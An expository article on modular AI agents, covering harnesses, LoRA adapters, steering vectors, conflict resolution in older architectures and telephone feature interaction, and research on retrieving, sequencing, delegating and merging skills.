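# Modular architectures for general-purpose agents: combining, coordinating and rewriting personality and skill modules

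## What is a modular agent, and where did the idea come from?

A modular agent is an AI agent built from parts that people make separately and can add, remove or replace one at a time. The parts usually include a large language model, a personality that sets the tone of the replies, and skills, each for one kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets or checking accounts. The main practical reason to build agents this way is that a new skill costs far less than a new model.

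The idea is much older than language models. In the 1970s and 1980s Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, worked on a theory of minds composed of many small specialised agents. Rodney Brooks built a robot at MIT whose control system grew in layers. Telephone companies spent decades adding features such as call forwarding to exchanges that already worked. All of them needed a way to settle which action happens when two parts, each working correctly, call for different actions at the same time.

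One example is an office assistant with four parts. Its base model is the language model that the other parts share and act through. Its personality is a short written instruction to be informal and keep answers to about two sentences. Its spreadsheet skill consists of instructions and a script for reading and editing workbooks. Its audit skill is a set of instructions for checking accounts, including one to explain every finding in full. An employee asks the assistant whether the March expenses add up.

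The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, puts the personality text, the skill texts and the employee's question into the context window, the text the model reads each time it runs. The model produces a request to run the spreadsheet script. The harness runs the script, adds the totals to the context and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a reply instead of a request. *SkVM* (2026), a paper about running the same skills on different models, describes the cycle, usually called the ReAct loop, as reasoning, calling a tool, observing the result and reasoning again. The agent is the whole arrangement, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines as a system that wraps one or more model calls with external interaction.

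Some engineers use "harness" for a whole product such as Claude Code, and others use it for the software that scores agents on a benchmark. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes four necessary conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools through which the model can perceive and change something outside itself; active management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. For the office assistant, that control could be a file permission that prevents changes to the original ledger. Macedo applied this conceptual proposal to six coding agents and some edge cases, but didn't measure performance.

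*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness more broadly, with the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", and so counts skills as part of it. For questions about modularity, a narrower definition works better, in which the harness loads the personality and the two skills as separate modules, runs tools and passes results back.

A module is any part of the agent that somebody makes separately and can add, remove or replace. Its interface is everything that has to hold at the boundary for the replacement to work. This is easy to underestimate, because even a skill stored in a single folder can depend on the harness that runs it. Suppose the spreadsheet skill's instructions are to hand each sheet to a separate helper. *SkVM* points out that some harnesses can start such helpers and run them in parallel, while others can only take one step at a time. The same folder would then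 work in one product and fail in another.

### Five places for a module

The simplest place for a module is the context, where the harness inserts it as text and the model reads it along with everything else. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists role descriptions and skills, both plain Markdown files, among the normal components of a harness. It describes the harness's aim as giving the model everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. A text module needs no training, anyone can read it, and deleting the file removes it. However, its effect depends entirely on how the model responds to the words, and it shares the context window with all the other text the harness has loaded.

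A soft prompt occupies the same position but consists of trained vectors instead of words. Before a language model processes a text, it converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. To make a soft prompt, a developer freezes the model and trains a few vectors to produce the wanted behaviour. The harness then places them ahead of the converted text. If the model's vectors have 4,096 entries each, a soft prompt of twenty vectors has 81,920 trained numbers. These vectors need not correspond to any words, so nobody can tell what the module is for by reading the file.

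An adapter changes the calculation. Most of a language model consists of large matrices of weights, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, now the usual kind of adapter, which freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

ΔW = (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the correction. For an input x, the layer computes W₀x + (α/r)BAx. With a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, A maps the 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers, and B maps those to 4,096 outputs. A and B each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries, so 131,072 numbers are trained instead of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix, or 1/128 as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the input and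 output sizes.

The adapter can use fewer parameters because it assumes that the change a task requires is simple enough to pass through 16 channels, even where the matrix itself is not simple. This assumption has worked well. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the *LoRA* paper reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the GPU memory compared with full fine-tuning. It also reported equal or better quality on the four models it tested.

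An engineer can keep the finished adapter as a separate file and plug it in when needed, or permanently add ΔW to W₀, as *DAgent* (2025) explains. Merging avoids extra computation when the model runs, but the adapter then stops being a module in any practical sense, because no one can tell from the sum alone which part came from W₀ and which from ΔW.

A steering vector is smaller still, at 4,096 numbers, and takes almost no space to store. As a model runs, each layer passes a vector of activations h to the next. The harness can add a fixed vector v, multiplied by a chosen strength c, so that h becomes h + cv. A common way to make v is to record activations on texts that show a trait and on texts that lack it, then subtract the second average from the first. For the office assistant, the two sets of texts might be chatty emails and formal ones. Changing c strengthens, weakens or reverses the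 trait while the model is running.

Finally, a module can sit outside the model's run, as an ordinary program or as a sub-agent, which is a separate model run with its own context. The harness passes it part of the task and gets a result back. Macedo recommends ordinary code for steps too sensitive to leave to the model. Adding up a column of expenses is a fair example.

The same content can often be stored in more than one of these places. The informal personality could be a paragraph of text, an adapter trained on casual correspondence or a steering vector. The audit skill has fewer options because it is an ordered procedure, which a single direction in activation space is unlikely to encode.

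### Which part gets to act?

Minsky published his theory in 1987 as a book, *The Society of Mind*. The theory grew partly out of work on a robot that stacked blocks. *Examining the Society of Mind* quotes his account of how the team wrote hundreds of small programs, with names like Move, See and Grasp, and found that no single method worked well by itself. Specialised agencies have their own internal representations and cannot read one another's. According to Minsky (1988), in *ONR Final Report 1988*, each therefore has to use what others do without access to how they do it. Managing agencies work from summaries, because the full detail from the agencies below them would overwhelm them.

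The book's section on *Conflict* uses the example of a child at play. An agent called Builder adds blocks to a tower, another called Wrecker knocks towers down, and both are subordinate to a third, Play-with-Blocks. A long disagreement over whether the tower is tall enough weakens Play-with-Blocks against its rivals instead of ending in a compromise. It then weakens Play, one level up, and eventually Eat or Sleep may take control.

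In *Papert's Principle*, Minsky (1988) argued that a fixed order of priority can still lead to mistakes, so he proposed adding administrators. One administrator judges quantities by appearance. It answers "more" for something taller, "less" for something thinner, and gives no answer for something both taller and thinner, which leaves the question to other agents. Minsky offered much of this as conjecture and only sketched how it would work as a control system.

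In the 1988 report, Minsky also considered the obvious alternative to modules, a single highly connected network that learns several different kinds of task. He expected the tasks to interfere with one another, and the interference to get worse as networks grew. That forecast has not held in general, since today's base models are single networks that handle a great many tasks, and they have improved with size. But his reasoning is still useful. Once you add several numbers, the total no longer shows the influence of each, and a system that cannot separate the contributions cannot easily repair one of them. This applies to a merged adapter, which is such a sum. Minsky also saw a drawback to too much insulation between parts, which is that they accumulate information they can't share.

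*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a robot with no central controller. Each layer was a set of small modules that ran independently, and each added a competence to the layers below it. Level 0 kept the robot from touching anything, level 1 made it wander, and level 2 sent it towards distant places. The wiring between modules settled conflicts between layers. A higher layer could interfere with a lower one by inhibition, which blocks a module's output for a fixed time, or by suppression, which replaces the usual signal at a module's input with another.

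When someone walks towards the stationary robot with only level 0 running, the sonar detects the person. A module named Feelforce treats each nearby obstacle as a repulsive force and adds up the forces, and a module named Runaway sends a command to turn and retreat. When level 1 is also running, its Wander module produces a new heading about every ten seconds, and its Avoid module combines that heading with these forces so that it bends away from obstacles. Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's at the input of the module that turns the robot, so the robot moves around the person instead of retreating.

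Level 0 keeps running underneath. If something appears directly ahead, its Collide module still halts the robot, and if Avoid stops sending commands, Runaway's commands take effect again. At level 2, a planner suppresses the random headings and sends its own, which also pass through Avoid.

Brooks tested the robot only in simulation and during a few hours of wandering around a laboratory and a machine room, with a sonar-based substitute for the vision module planned for level 2. When faulty sonar readings led the robot to pick a goal behind a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall cancelled out, and it stopped. No module diagnosed the problem, but a module that begins a new search whenever the robot has been idle for a few seconds got it moving again.

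Brooks could add level 1 without editing level 0, which made the design highly modular. But he had to know level 0 well, because each suppression wire ended at a specific input of one module, and he chose those inputs by hand.

Avoid blends two influences into one heading. Other designs forbid blending. In winner-take-all selection, every candidate gets a score and only the highest scorer acts. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes a version of this in an older system called LIDA, where coalitions of small processes compete for a limited workspace and the system broadcasts the winner to memory and action. The rule prevents harmful compromises, such as steering halfway between two corridors and into the wall that separates them, but it also discards anything useful in the other candidates. In the office assistant, a strict contest between the personality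 and the audit skill would produce either a two-sentence reply or a full explanation, but not a two-sentence reply with the explanation attached.

Soar, a general architecture for intelligent behaviour that predates language models by decades, makes the choice an explicit step. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), some rules propose operators, which are candidate actions, and other rules evaluate them. Soar then selects a single operator, which is carried out by its own rules. In a water-jug puzzle from *NL2GenSym* (2025), Soar selects the operator for filling a jug if it has the highest preference among those proposed.

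If the preferences don't single out one operator, Soar registers an impasse. It opens a subordinate problem, called a substate, and repeats the cycle of proposing and selecting there until it reaches a decision. It then stores the result as a new rule, as Fan and Lan note, so the same tie doesn't require a second search. An office assistant built this way would register a tie between "answer in two sentences" and "explain every finding", and would leave a record of it.

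### Call waiting and call forwarding

Telephone engineers faced the problem at a much larger scale, with parts that different developers added over many years. They call an addition to the basic service a feature. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, writes such a system as B + F₁ + F₂ + …, where B is the basic service, each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for whatever operation combines them.

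Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature interaction*, give the classic case. Call waiting alerts a person who is already on the phone that another call has come in. Call forwarding on busy sends a call elsewhere when the line is engaged. Neither feature has a bug to fix, and each works as described for a subscriber who has only that one. But when a subscriber has both, a second call during a conversation triggers two incompatible actions. If the exchange forwards the call, the subscriber never gets the alert, and if it sounds the alert, the call does not go where the subscriber asked.

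Features used by two different people can also clash. Calder and colleagues describe a caller, A, whose screening list forbids calls to C. A calls B, who forwards the call to C, so either the screening or the forwarding must fail. The two features may be in different parts of the network, where nobody sees them together.

These interactions are frequent. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight common features at the research company Bellcore and found specified interactions in 20 of the 28 possible pairs, 37 interactions in all. That count includes only interactions that engineers had already found and written down, between features of the telephone network as it then stood. Calder and colleagues judged that with more features the number of scenarios grows too fast for manual inspection or simple testing.

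Engineers settled the known cases one at a time. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989) describes the method, which was to go through the existing features and work out how the new one should logically behave with each. Griffeth reported that the control software often simply switched one feature off while the other was active. Running the features in a fixed order can work better, because it can keep both. Alianza's *Feature cheat sheet*, part of a vendor's manual for telephone software, specifies that diversion on busy must run after call waiting. The subscriber gets the alert first, and if call waiting then returns "busy", the diversion can still act on it.

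Zave looked at priorities more generally. Suppose features F₁ and F₂ both apply when a line is busy, under conditions E₁ and E₂, and F₂ has the higher priority. When both conditions hold, F₁ does nothing, contrary to its own description. Without the priority rule, an engineer adding F₂ would have to change F₁'s condition to "E₁ and not E₂". So the interaction is intentional, and a by-product of the modularity that lets people add features without changing the old ones. Zave complained that most of the literature treats every interaction as a fault. Some are useful, as when a personal directory turns the number of an incoming call into a friend's name.

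*Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony* (Lennox and Schulzrinne, 2000) proposed that users write one program for what to do when the phone is busy, instead of selecting separate features. The features then can't clash, because they are no longer separate modules. The paper also noted that programmable services are difficult to manage because nobody can list all the possible services in advance, and untrained users may create them.

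### One model in place of the wiring

Written skills for language-model agents are in that position, since anyone who can write instructions can make one. The way of settling conflicts has also changed. Brooks placed suppression wires, Soar's designers built preferences and impasses, and telephone engineers wrote down orders and priorities. In each case, someone specified either the outcome of a conflict or the procedure for deciding it, and other engineers could look up what had been specified.

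A harness still gives engineers this kind of control over part of an agent's work, such as which tools exist, which files the model may change and which modules it sees. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* seems to overstate this control when it says that the harness, not the model, determines how the agent acts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a harness that leaves reasoning entirely to the model and does not second-guess its outputs. Under that division of labour, the model weighs one loaded instruction against another.

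How much an engineer can control depends on where the modules are. A sub-agent returns a message, which the harness can check or discard. Two texts in one context, or a text and a soft prompt, have no such boundary between them because the same network processes both at once. Adapters and steering vectors add to the same sums. Lowering α weakens an adapter everywhere, not just where it conflicts with something else. There is no equivalent of the wire from Avoid to the input of the turning module.

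Nothing about language models rules out explicit arbitration. Fan and Lan compared ten older architectures with eight agent frameworks and forty-two more specialised systems, and found many of the older mechanisms in some modern form. One system, GraSP, combines the selection of several skills with verification, repair and a fallback. But they found five combinations in none of the modern systems, including Soar's full sequence of a typed impasse, an isolated substate and a stored resolution. Their coding is provisional, and they do not claim that independent coders would agree with it.

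The reply to the employee with the March expenses therefore depends on how the base model reconciles "two sentences or so" with "explain every finding in full". It may be a long explanation in a casual tone, or a short, friendly answer with half the findings missing. The result may change with the wording of the question or when someone swaps in a newer base model, and neither text file specifies which instruction takes priority.

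## How does an agent find, order and delegate to its skills?

The office assistant has to reconcile "two sentences or so" with "explain every finding in full" only if both instructions are in its context. The harness always loads the personality. The audit skill usually enters the context because the model picked it from a list, which may contain five skills or several thousand.

Most of today's agent products can load written skills in a format called Agent Skills, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in October 2025. A skill in this format is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a header with the skill's name and a one-line description, followed by the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and other resources such as templates. The audit skill's description might be "check expense claims against receipts and company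 limits", and its folder might include a copy of the travel policy and a script that compares totals.

The harness loads all this in stages, which engineers call progressive disclosure. *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) describes the common pattern. At the start, the harness puts only the skills' names and one-line descriptions into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context. When the employee asks about the March expenses, the model compares the question with these descriptions and requests the file that seems to fit. The harness then adds the full text of the audit skill to the context, and the model follows it, running the script when instructed. The travel policy stays on disk unless the model opens it.

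Loading only skill descriptions instead of full skills saves a great deal of space. Ling and colleagues collected 40,285 skills from a public marketplace, skills.sh, in February 2026. The SKILL.md files had an average length of 1,895 tokens and a median of 1,414, and the longest had 116,239. At the average length, 200 skills loaded in full would take up about 379,000 tokens, while 200 descriptions of 40 tokens each would take up 8,000.

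The drawback of this saving is that the model's first choice of skill depends on a one-line description. If the description is vague, the model may never open a skill with excellent instructions. The description can also be wrong, by accident or because someone wrote a malicious skill.

### How much do skills help?

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled comparison so far of agents with and without skills. It covers 87 tasks in eight domains, with skills that people had written independently of the benchmark. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with its skills available and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. The task instructions never named a skill, so the agents had to find the skills through their descriptions. A fixed test script checked whether each result passed.

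Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination of model and harness improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain depended on the harness as well as the model. With the same skills and tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.8 points in Google's Gemini CLI and 19.0 in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

The benefit was greatest where the model lacked a particular procedure. One task was to use US streamflow records to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs passed. The skill specified the US Geological Survey's standard distribution and the function calls to fit it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. Gains averaged 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models already have most of the usual procedures.

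These averages are probably higher than an ordinary user would see. Reviewers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Li and colleagues also chose skills from the top quarter by quality, with a mean score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for published skills in general. Each task also came with the right skills already in place. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) criticises almost all existing evidence for this, because deployed agents choose from whatever library is installed. It proposes to compare no skill, a hand-picked skill and automatic choice from a library, but it has no results yet.

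The pass rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks when skills were available, by at most 7.4 points. Each task had 54 runs in each condition, so the largest drop amounts to four runs and some of the smaller ones to a single run, and chance could account for many of them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports larger drops on an earlier version of the benchmark, where skills harmed performance on 16 of 84 tasks, one of them by 39.3 points. Both the tasks and the models changed between versions, so the smaller drops in the later version don't show that skills have become less harmful.

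The records of individual runs show more clearly how skills cause harm. In a cruise-control task, the skill steered agents towards a heavy optimisation method when a simpler one would have given a valid answer. In an exam-scheduling task, models followed a general recipe instead of the better strategy they used without it. Other skills required a tool that the agents couldn't debug. Li and colleagues attribute all these failures to skills that prescribe one correct procedure without describing when it applies or what to do if it fails. They propose that the header of SKILL.md should state the resources the skill is expected to use, its limits and a fallback that uses fewer resources.

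More skills didn't always help either. Tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, but tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Longer contexts or conflicting skills could be responsible. But the comparison is between different tasks, and those with four or more skills may have been harder to improve.

### Finding one skill among thousands

By the end of April 2026, Li and colleagues had counted about two million published skills, with some double counting between sources. A large company or a shared registry could easily offer an agent thousands of them. As the library grows, the list of descriptions gets longer and the entries become harder to tell apart. In the marketplace that Ling and colleagues studied, 46.3% of skills shared a name with at least one other, ignoring capital letters and special characters.

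*SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a library with three skills that look relevant to a request for a transcript with timestamps. Only speech-to-text, the right skill, can produce the transcript offline, by transcribing recordings on the user's own computer and adding timestamps. Audio-transcriber sends files to a cloud service, and video-subtitle-sync adjusts the timing of existing subtitles.

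Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of such near misses. They started with a pool of 78,361 skills and 75 tasks with known answers, then added 780 plausible but wrong skills, about 1% more. Keyword search then ranked a correct skill first for 21 tasks, down from 26. For the best off-the-shelf embedding model, which converts texts into vectors and ranks skills by their closeness to the task, the count fell only from 49 to 47.

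Their main experiment tested what the ranking system should read. The strongest untrained system put a correct skill first on 24.0% of tasks when it read only names and descriptions, and on 68.0% when it also read the instructions. Two simpler systems improved by similar amounts, from 18.7% to 56.0% and from 25.3% to 64.0%. This measure is lenient because 51 of the 75 tasks needed several skills, and ranking any one of them first counted as a success.

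To test whether the descriptions were just badly written, Zheng and colleagues had a language model write new descriptions of the correct skills from their full text. The systems then put a correct skill first on 52.7% to 61.3% of tasks, a large improvement but still 6.7 to 21.3 points below their results with the full text. So better descriptions would recover much of the loss, but some of the useful detail doesn't fit into a summary.

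SkillRouter uses the full text of each skill. One small model compares the task with stored vectors for the whole library and keeps the 20 closest skills. A second model then reads the task together with each of the 20 and ranks them. With 1.2 billion parameters in total, the system reached 74.0%, compared with 68.0% for an untrained pair of models 13 times as large. About 10% of the skills chosen as wrong answers for training had to be removed because they were probably equivalent to the right one under another name.

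This kind of router is compatible with progressive disclosure because it runs outside the agent's context. It can read 80,000 full texts without using the agent's tokens, and the agent still sees only a short list of names and descriptions. Zheng and colleagues report that the better ranking also improved task success across four coding agents, with larger gains for the more capable ones.

Another approach is to improve the skill descriptions. *Skill++* (2026) describes a method that compares each new skill with its closest neighbours in the library and rewrites its description around what makes it different. The method also lists related tasks that the skill does not cover and makes an overlapping name more specific. Every claim in the new description has to come from the skill's text. In the SkillRouter experiments, however, the performance of a router trained on ordinary descriptions fell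 from 51.3% to 32.0% when only the correct skills received new ones. This diagnostic test did not rewrite the whole library, but it suggests that a trained router and the descriptions it reads have to change together.

### Skills that need other skills

All of these methods score each skill by how well it matches the task, so they can miss a skill that is needed but not mentioned in the task. If the March receipts are scanned images, the audit skill can't work until another skill has turned them into text, but there is nothing about scans in the employee's question. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) lists dependency-aware retrieval, which takes prerequisites into account, as one of two main ways to use a library's structure. The other narrows the search from broad categories to specific entries.

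Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Skills*, built a version of the dependency approach. Before any task arrives, their system draws a graph of the library. If one skill's output matches another's input, it adds an arrow from the first to the second. A language model checks a limited number of other likely pairs and adds further links. When a task comes in, ordinary text search gives each skill a starting score, and the system then spreads the scores along the links:

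s ← αp + (1 − α)Tᵀs

p holds the starting scores, T describes how much of a skill's score passes to each of its neighbours, and α is the share that returns to the starting point at every step. The system repeats the update until the scores stop changing. It then combines these scores with direct text matches and loads up to eight skills within a fixed length limit.

Scores also travel backwards, from a skill to the skills that supply its input. Suppose a library contains only the audit skill, which matches the question perfectly, and the receipt reader, which doesn't match at all. An arrow runs from the reader to the audit skill. With α = 0.5, the scores settle at 2/3 for the audit skill and 1/3 for the reader. If scores could only follow the arrow forwards, the reader would score 0.

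Liu and colleagues tested this on SkillsBench with GPT-5.2 Codex, using libraries of different sizes. They compared it with giving the agent the whole library and with an ordinary similarity search. The numbers are average task scores in percent.

| Skills in library | Whole library | Similarity search | Graph-of-Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32.5 | 21.2 | 32.1 |
| 500 | 26.0 | 20.7 | 31.4 |
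| 1,000 | 27.4 | 21.5 | 34.4 |
| 2,000 | 26.7 | 23.8 | 31.3 |

At 200 skills, using the graph instead of the whole library made no difference to the score. The whole-library agent's score fell mostly between 200 and 500 skills and then stayed roughly level, but its token use kept rising, to 5.84 million per task at 2,000 skills, compared with 1.14 million with the graph. Liu and colleagues ran each setting only twice and did not test individual differences for significance. They rely on the consistency of the pattern, which also held for two other models.

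Removing the backward links at 1,000 skills reduced the score from 34.4 to 25.3. That is worse than the 29.3 without spreading scores, because forward links fill the limited space with skills that use the audit's output instead of skills that supply its input. In the 200-skill library, 59 skills had no links, so the method could find them only by text search. The graph also has no links between conflicting skills, so the method can load two skills that give opposite instructions.

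### Choosing a whole sequence

Even a good set of skills leaves open how many to load and in what order. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents*, treat all of this as one prediction. Their system, SkillComposer, picks skills from a fixed library of 196, one after another, until it produces a stop symbol. For a task x and a sequence of skills z₁, z₂, …, zₙ followed by the stop symbol zₙ₊₁, the probability is

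p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · … · p(zₙ₊₁ | x, z₁, …, zₙ)

One task is to find the Michigan river stations that flooded in a given week. SkillComposer chooses a skill that fetches the official flood levels, then one that downloads the river data, then one that compares the two. The third choice depends on the first two, whereas a retriever would score each skill without regard to the others.

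The part that makes these choices has only 3.9 million trained parameters, on top of a frozen text model. Two additional outputs estimate how many skills the task needs and which are relevant regardless of order. The system also adds a word-matching score at each step, because many skills appear in only one or two training tasks. Most of the 9,872 training examples are synthetic, and only 65 come from real tasks.

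A version of SkillComposer trained only on synthetic tasks scored 62.9 on those 65 real tasks, using a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary skills. Plain word matching scored 60.6 when it always returned two skills and 74.2 when it was given the correct number in advance. The remaining difficulty therefore seems to lie as much in deciding how many skills to return as in judging which are relevant.

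Zhao and colleagues then gave the chosen skills to two coding agents on 75 SkillsBench tasks, with three attempts per task. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the pass rate was 22.2% without skills, 29.3% with all 196 skills in the prompt, 44.0% with the three most similar skills, 45.3% with SkillComposer and 51.1% with the hand-picked skills. With Gemini 3 Pro, it was 41.8% with the three most similar skills and 44.0% with SkillComposer.

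SkillComposer led similarity search by three runs out of 225 on Codex and by five on Gemini. It also used slightly fewer tokens, about 1.03 million per run on Codex compared with 1.09 million. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version on data that included real SkillsBench tasks, and they don't specify in the main text which version they ran in the agent test. Most of the benefit came from loading a few relevant skills instead of none or all of them. Conditioning each choice on the earlier ones added little detectable benefit in this test.

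The success of similarity search here is hard to reconcile with its failure in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, because both groups used GPT-5.2 Codex, SkillsBench tasks and a library of about 200 skills. Similarity search was 15 points better than providing the whole library here, but 11 points worse in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The groups used different embedding models, scoring and ways of presenting the library. Liu and colleagues also cut each retrieved skill to 2,400 characters, or roughly 600 tokens, which is less than half the median length of a published skill. Their agents could still open the full file, but some may have worked from the shortened version. Until someone runs both setups side by side, neither result is a safe guide to how well similarity search works in general.

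An agent also has to use the skill it finds. Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, compared several retrievers and found that only part of the improvement in retrieval carried over to task results. They trained a single model to do both. It writes a description of the skill it needs, receives the closest match from a search engine and continues to an answer. The final stage of training rewards it only for correct answers. They report average gains over the untrained models of 66.59% at 4 billion parameters and 34.82% at 8 billion. Those gains include everything the models learned in training, so they don't measure the value of combining search and use.

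### Handing the task to a sub-agent

Retrieval and sequencing still put every chosen skill into the same context, next to the personality. A sub-agent keeps them apart. The main assistant could send the March accounts to a separate run that loads only the audit skill. That run would produce a full explanation of every finding, because it never receives the instruction to be brief. The main assistant would then write two friendly sentences and attach the full report as a file. Neither run reads both instructions. (Adapters allow another kind of separation, since a harness can switch them within a single run.)

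The first drawback is that the sub-agent has only the information the main agent passes on. If the employee mentioned earlier that the company had approved one expensive trip, and the main agent leaves this out, the audit will flag the trip as a violation. The main agent, in turn, gets a conclusion without the steps that led to it, which makes a wrong conclusion harder to notice.

Second, delegation can use more tokens, although it sometimes saves them. Suppose the conversation so far is 10,000 tokens long and the audit takes ten model runs, each adding 1,000 tokens. Within the main context, the model reads 10,000 tokens on the first run, 11,000 on the second and so on, for a total of 145,000. A sub-agent that starts with a 3,000-token brief reads 75,000. The main agent reads another 20,500, once to delegate and once to use a 500-token result, which brings the total to 95,500. But if the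 sub-agent also has to read 8,000 tokens of accounts that the main agent had already loaded, the total rises to 175,500. Delegation therefore saves tokens when the subtask is long and needs little background, but wastes them when both agents have to read the same material. Storing and reusing processed text would lower the cost of reading these tokens but not eliminate it.

In an additional SkillsBench condition, one agent session wrote skills for a task, and a fresh session then had to solve the task with only those skills. On all three combinations of model and harness, results were 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills. When Li and colleagues examined some of the most extreme cases, they found that 10 of 12 solving sessions in the Codex and Gemini runs never opened or mentioned the skills.

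When the second session did use them, it could inherit a mistake. For a task about a 3D scan, the first session wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres and built the conversion into a script. Both solving sessions ran the script without questioning it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, although every other step was correct. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the case illustrates an unchecked assumption more than a clear factual error. The experiment also differed from ordinary delegation because the first session was told not to solve the task.

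Earlier multi-agent systems had similar problems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 types of failure from the execution records of several such systems. Five concern system design, such as agents repeating finished steps or not recognising when to stop. Six occur between agents, for example when one withholds information, ignores what another has reported or fails to ask about an unclear request. The other three are stopping too early, checking too little and checking incorrectly.

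That catalogue predates the current models, so it is a poor guide to how often each failure happens now. It still lists useful things to test at the boundary between two runs. For the office assistant, a harness could check that the brief includes the approved exceptions, that the sub-agent's report covers every account, and that the main agent opened the report before it replied.

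## How are separately trained skills joined in one model?

Suppose the office assistant's spreadsheet and audit skills are adapters instead of text files. Each works well when the harness loads it alone, but the March expenses require both. An engineer could add both sets of weights to the base model and use the resulting model for every request. The harness could instead keep the adapters separate and choose one for each request, which is called routing. Or the agent could switch adapters partway through the task, reading the workbook with the spreadsheet adapter and checking the totals with the audit adapter.

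### Adding the weights

To add skills, an engineer first computes a task vector for each one by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base

For an adapter, the task vector is the set of corrections ΔW that it makes to the model's matrices. The merged model then has the weights

θ = θ_base + Σ λᵢτᵢ

where λᵢ sets the strength of skill i. If every λᵢ is 1, the merge is a plain sum. If each is 1 divided by the number of skills, it is an average. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, credit this method, which researchers call task arithmetic, to a 2023 paper by Ilharco and colleagues.

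Suppose a model has only two weights, both 0 before training. The spreadsheet skill has the task vector (2, 0) and the audit skill has (0, 2), so their sum is (2, 2). A spreadsheet question that depends only on the first weight gets the same answer as before the merge. If the audit vector is (−1, 2) instead, the sum is (1, 2), and the first weight keeps only half the change from spreadsheet training. If the audit vector is (1, 2), the sum is (3, 2), and the first weight overshoots the value that spreadsheet training reached. Overlap can therefore harm a skill whether the vectors pull in opposite directions or the same one. Averaging the original vectors, (2, 0) and (0, 2), gives (1, 1), which halves the change each skill made to the weights.

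In a real network, even vectors that change different weights can affect each other. Suppose the output is the product of two weights that both start at 1, so the base output is 1. Raising either weight alone to 3 raises the output to 3, an increase of 2. If the two effects added up, raising both weights would give 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, but the output is 3 × 3 = 9. The extra 4 comes from the interaction between the two changes.

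Zhu and colleagues, in August 2026, measured this kind of interaction in language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with neither skill, with each skill alone and with both, and recorded its logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. If two skills A and B don't interact, the merged model's logits should be

ℓ_add = ℓ_A + ℓ_B − ℓ_base

This comparison is not affected by nonlinearity along each vector, because ℓ_A and ℓ_B come from real runs at the same strengths as in the merge. If the toy model's output were the sum of the squared weights, the base output would be 2, each skill alone would give 10, and both together would give 18. Each skill's effect is nonlinear, but the skills do not interact, because 10 + 10 − 2 is also 18.

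They measured the distance between the merged model's next-token probabilities and this prediction, then divided it by the distance between the merged model's probabilities and the base model's. This interaction ratio is 0% when the effects add up perfectly. They scaled the task vectors to equal length, then averaged over 60 prompts of each kind and 36 combinations of strengths.

On code prompts, merging code with maths in a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave a ratio of about 2.5%, while merging code with safety gave 8.5%. This difference of 6.0 percentage points grew to 7.6 on general instructions but was only 0.1 on maths prompts. Whether two skills are compatible therefore depends on the input. The two-weight example suggests that this is because an input that uses only one of the weights can't reveal an interaction between them.

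The prompt format also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues put a set of public code prompts into the adapters' training template, the difference fell from 6.9 points to 0.3. In a chat template the adapters had never seen, it rose to 12.5, although the researchers had predicted a fall. A developer who tests a merge only in the training template could therefore miss most of the interaction. According to a companion paper, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), the training template mainly moves the merged model further from the base model, which makes the interaction look small by comparison.

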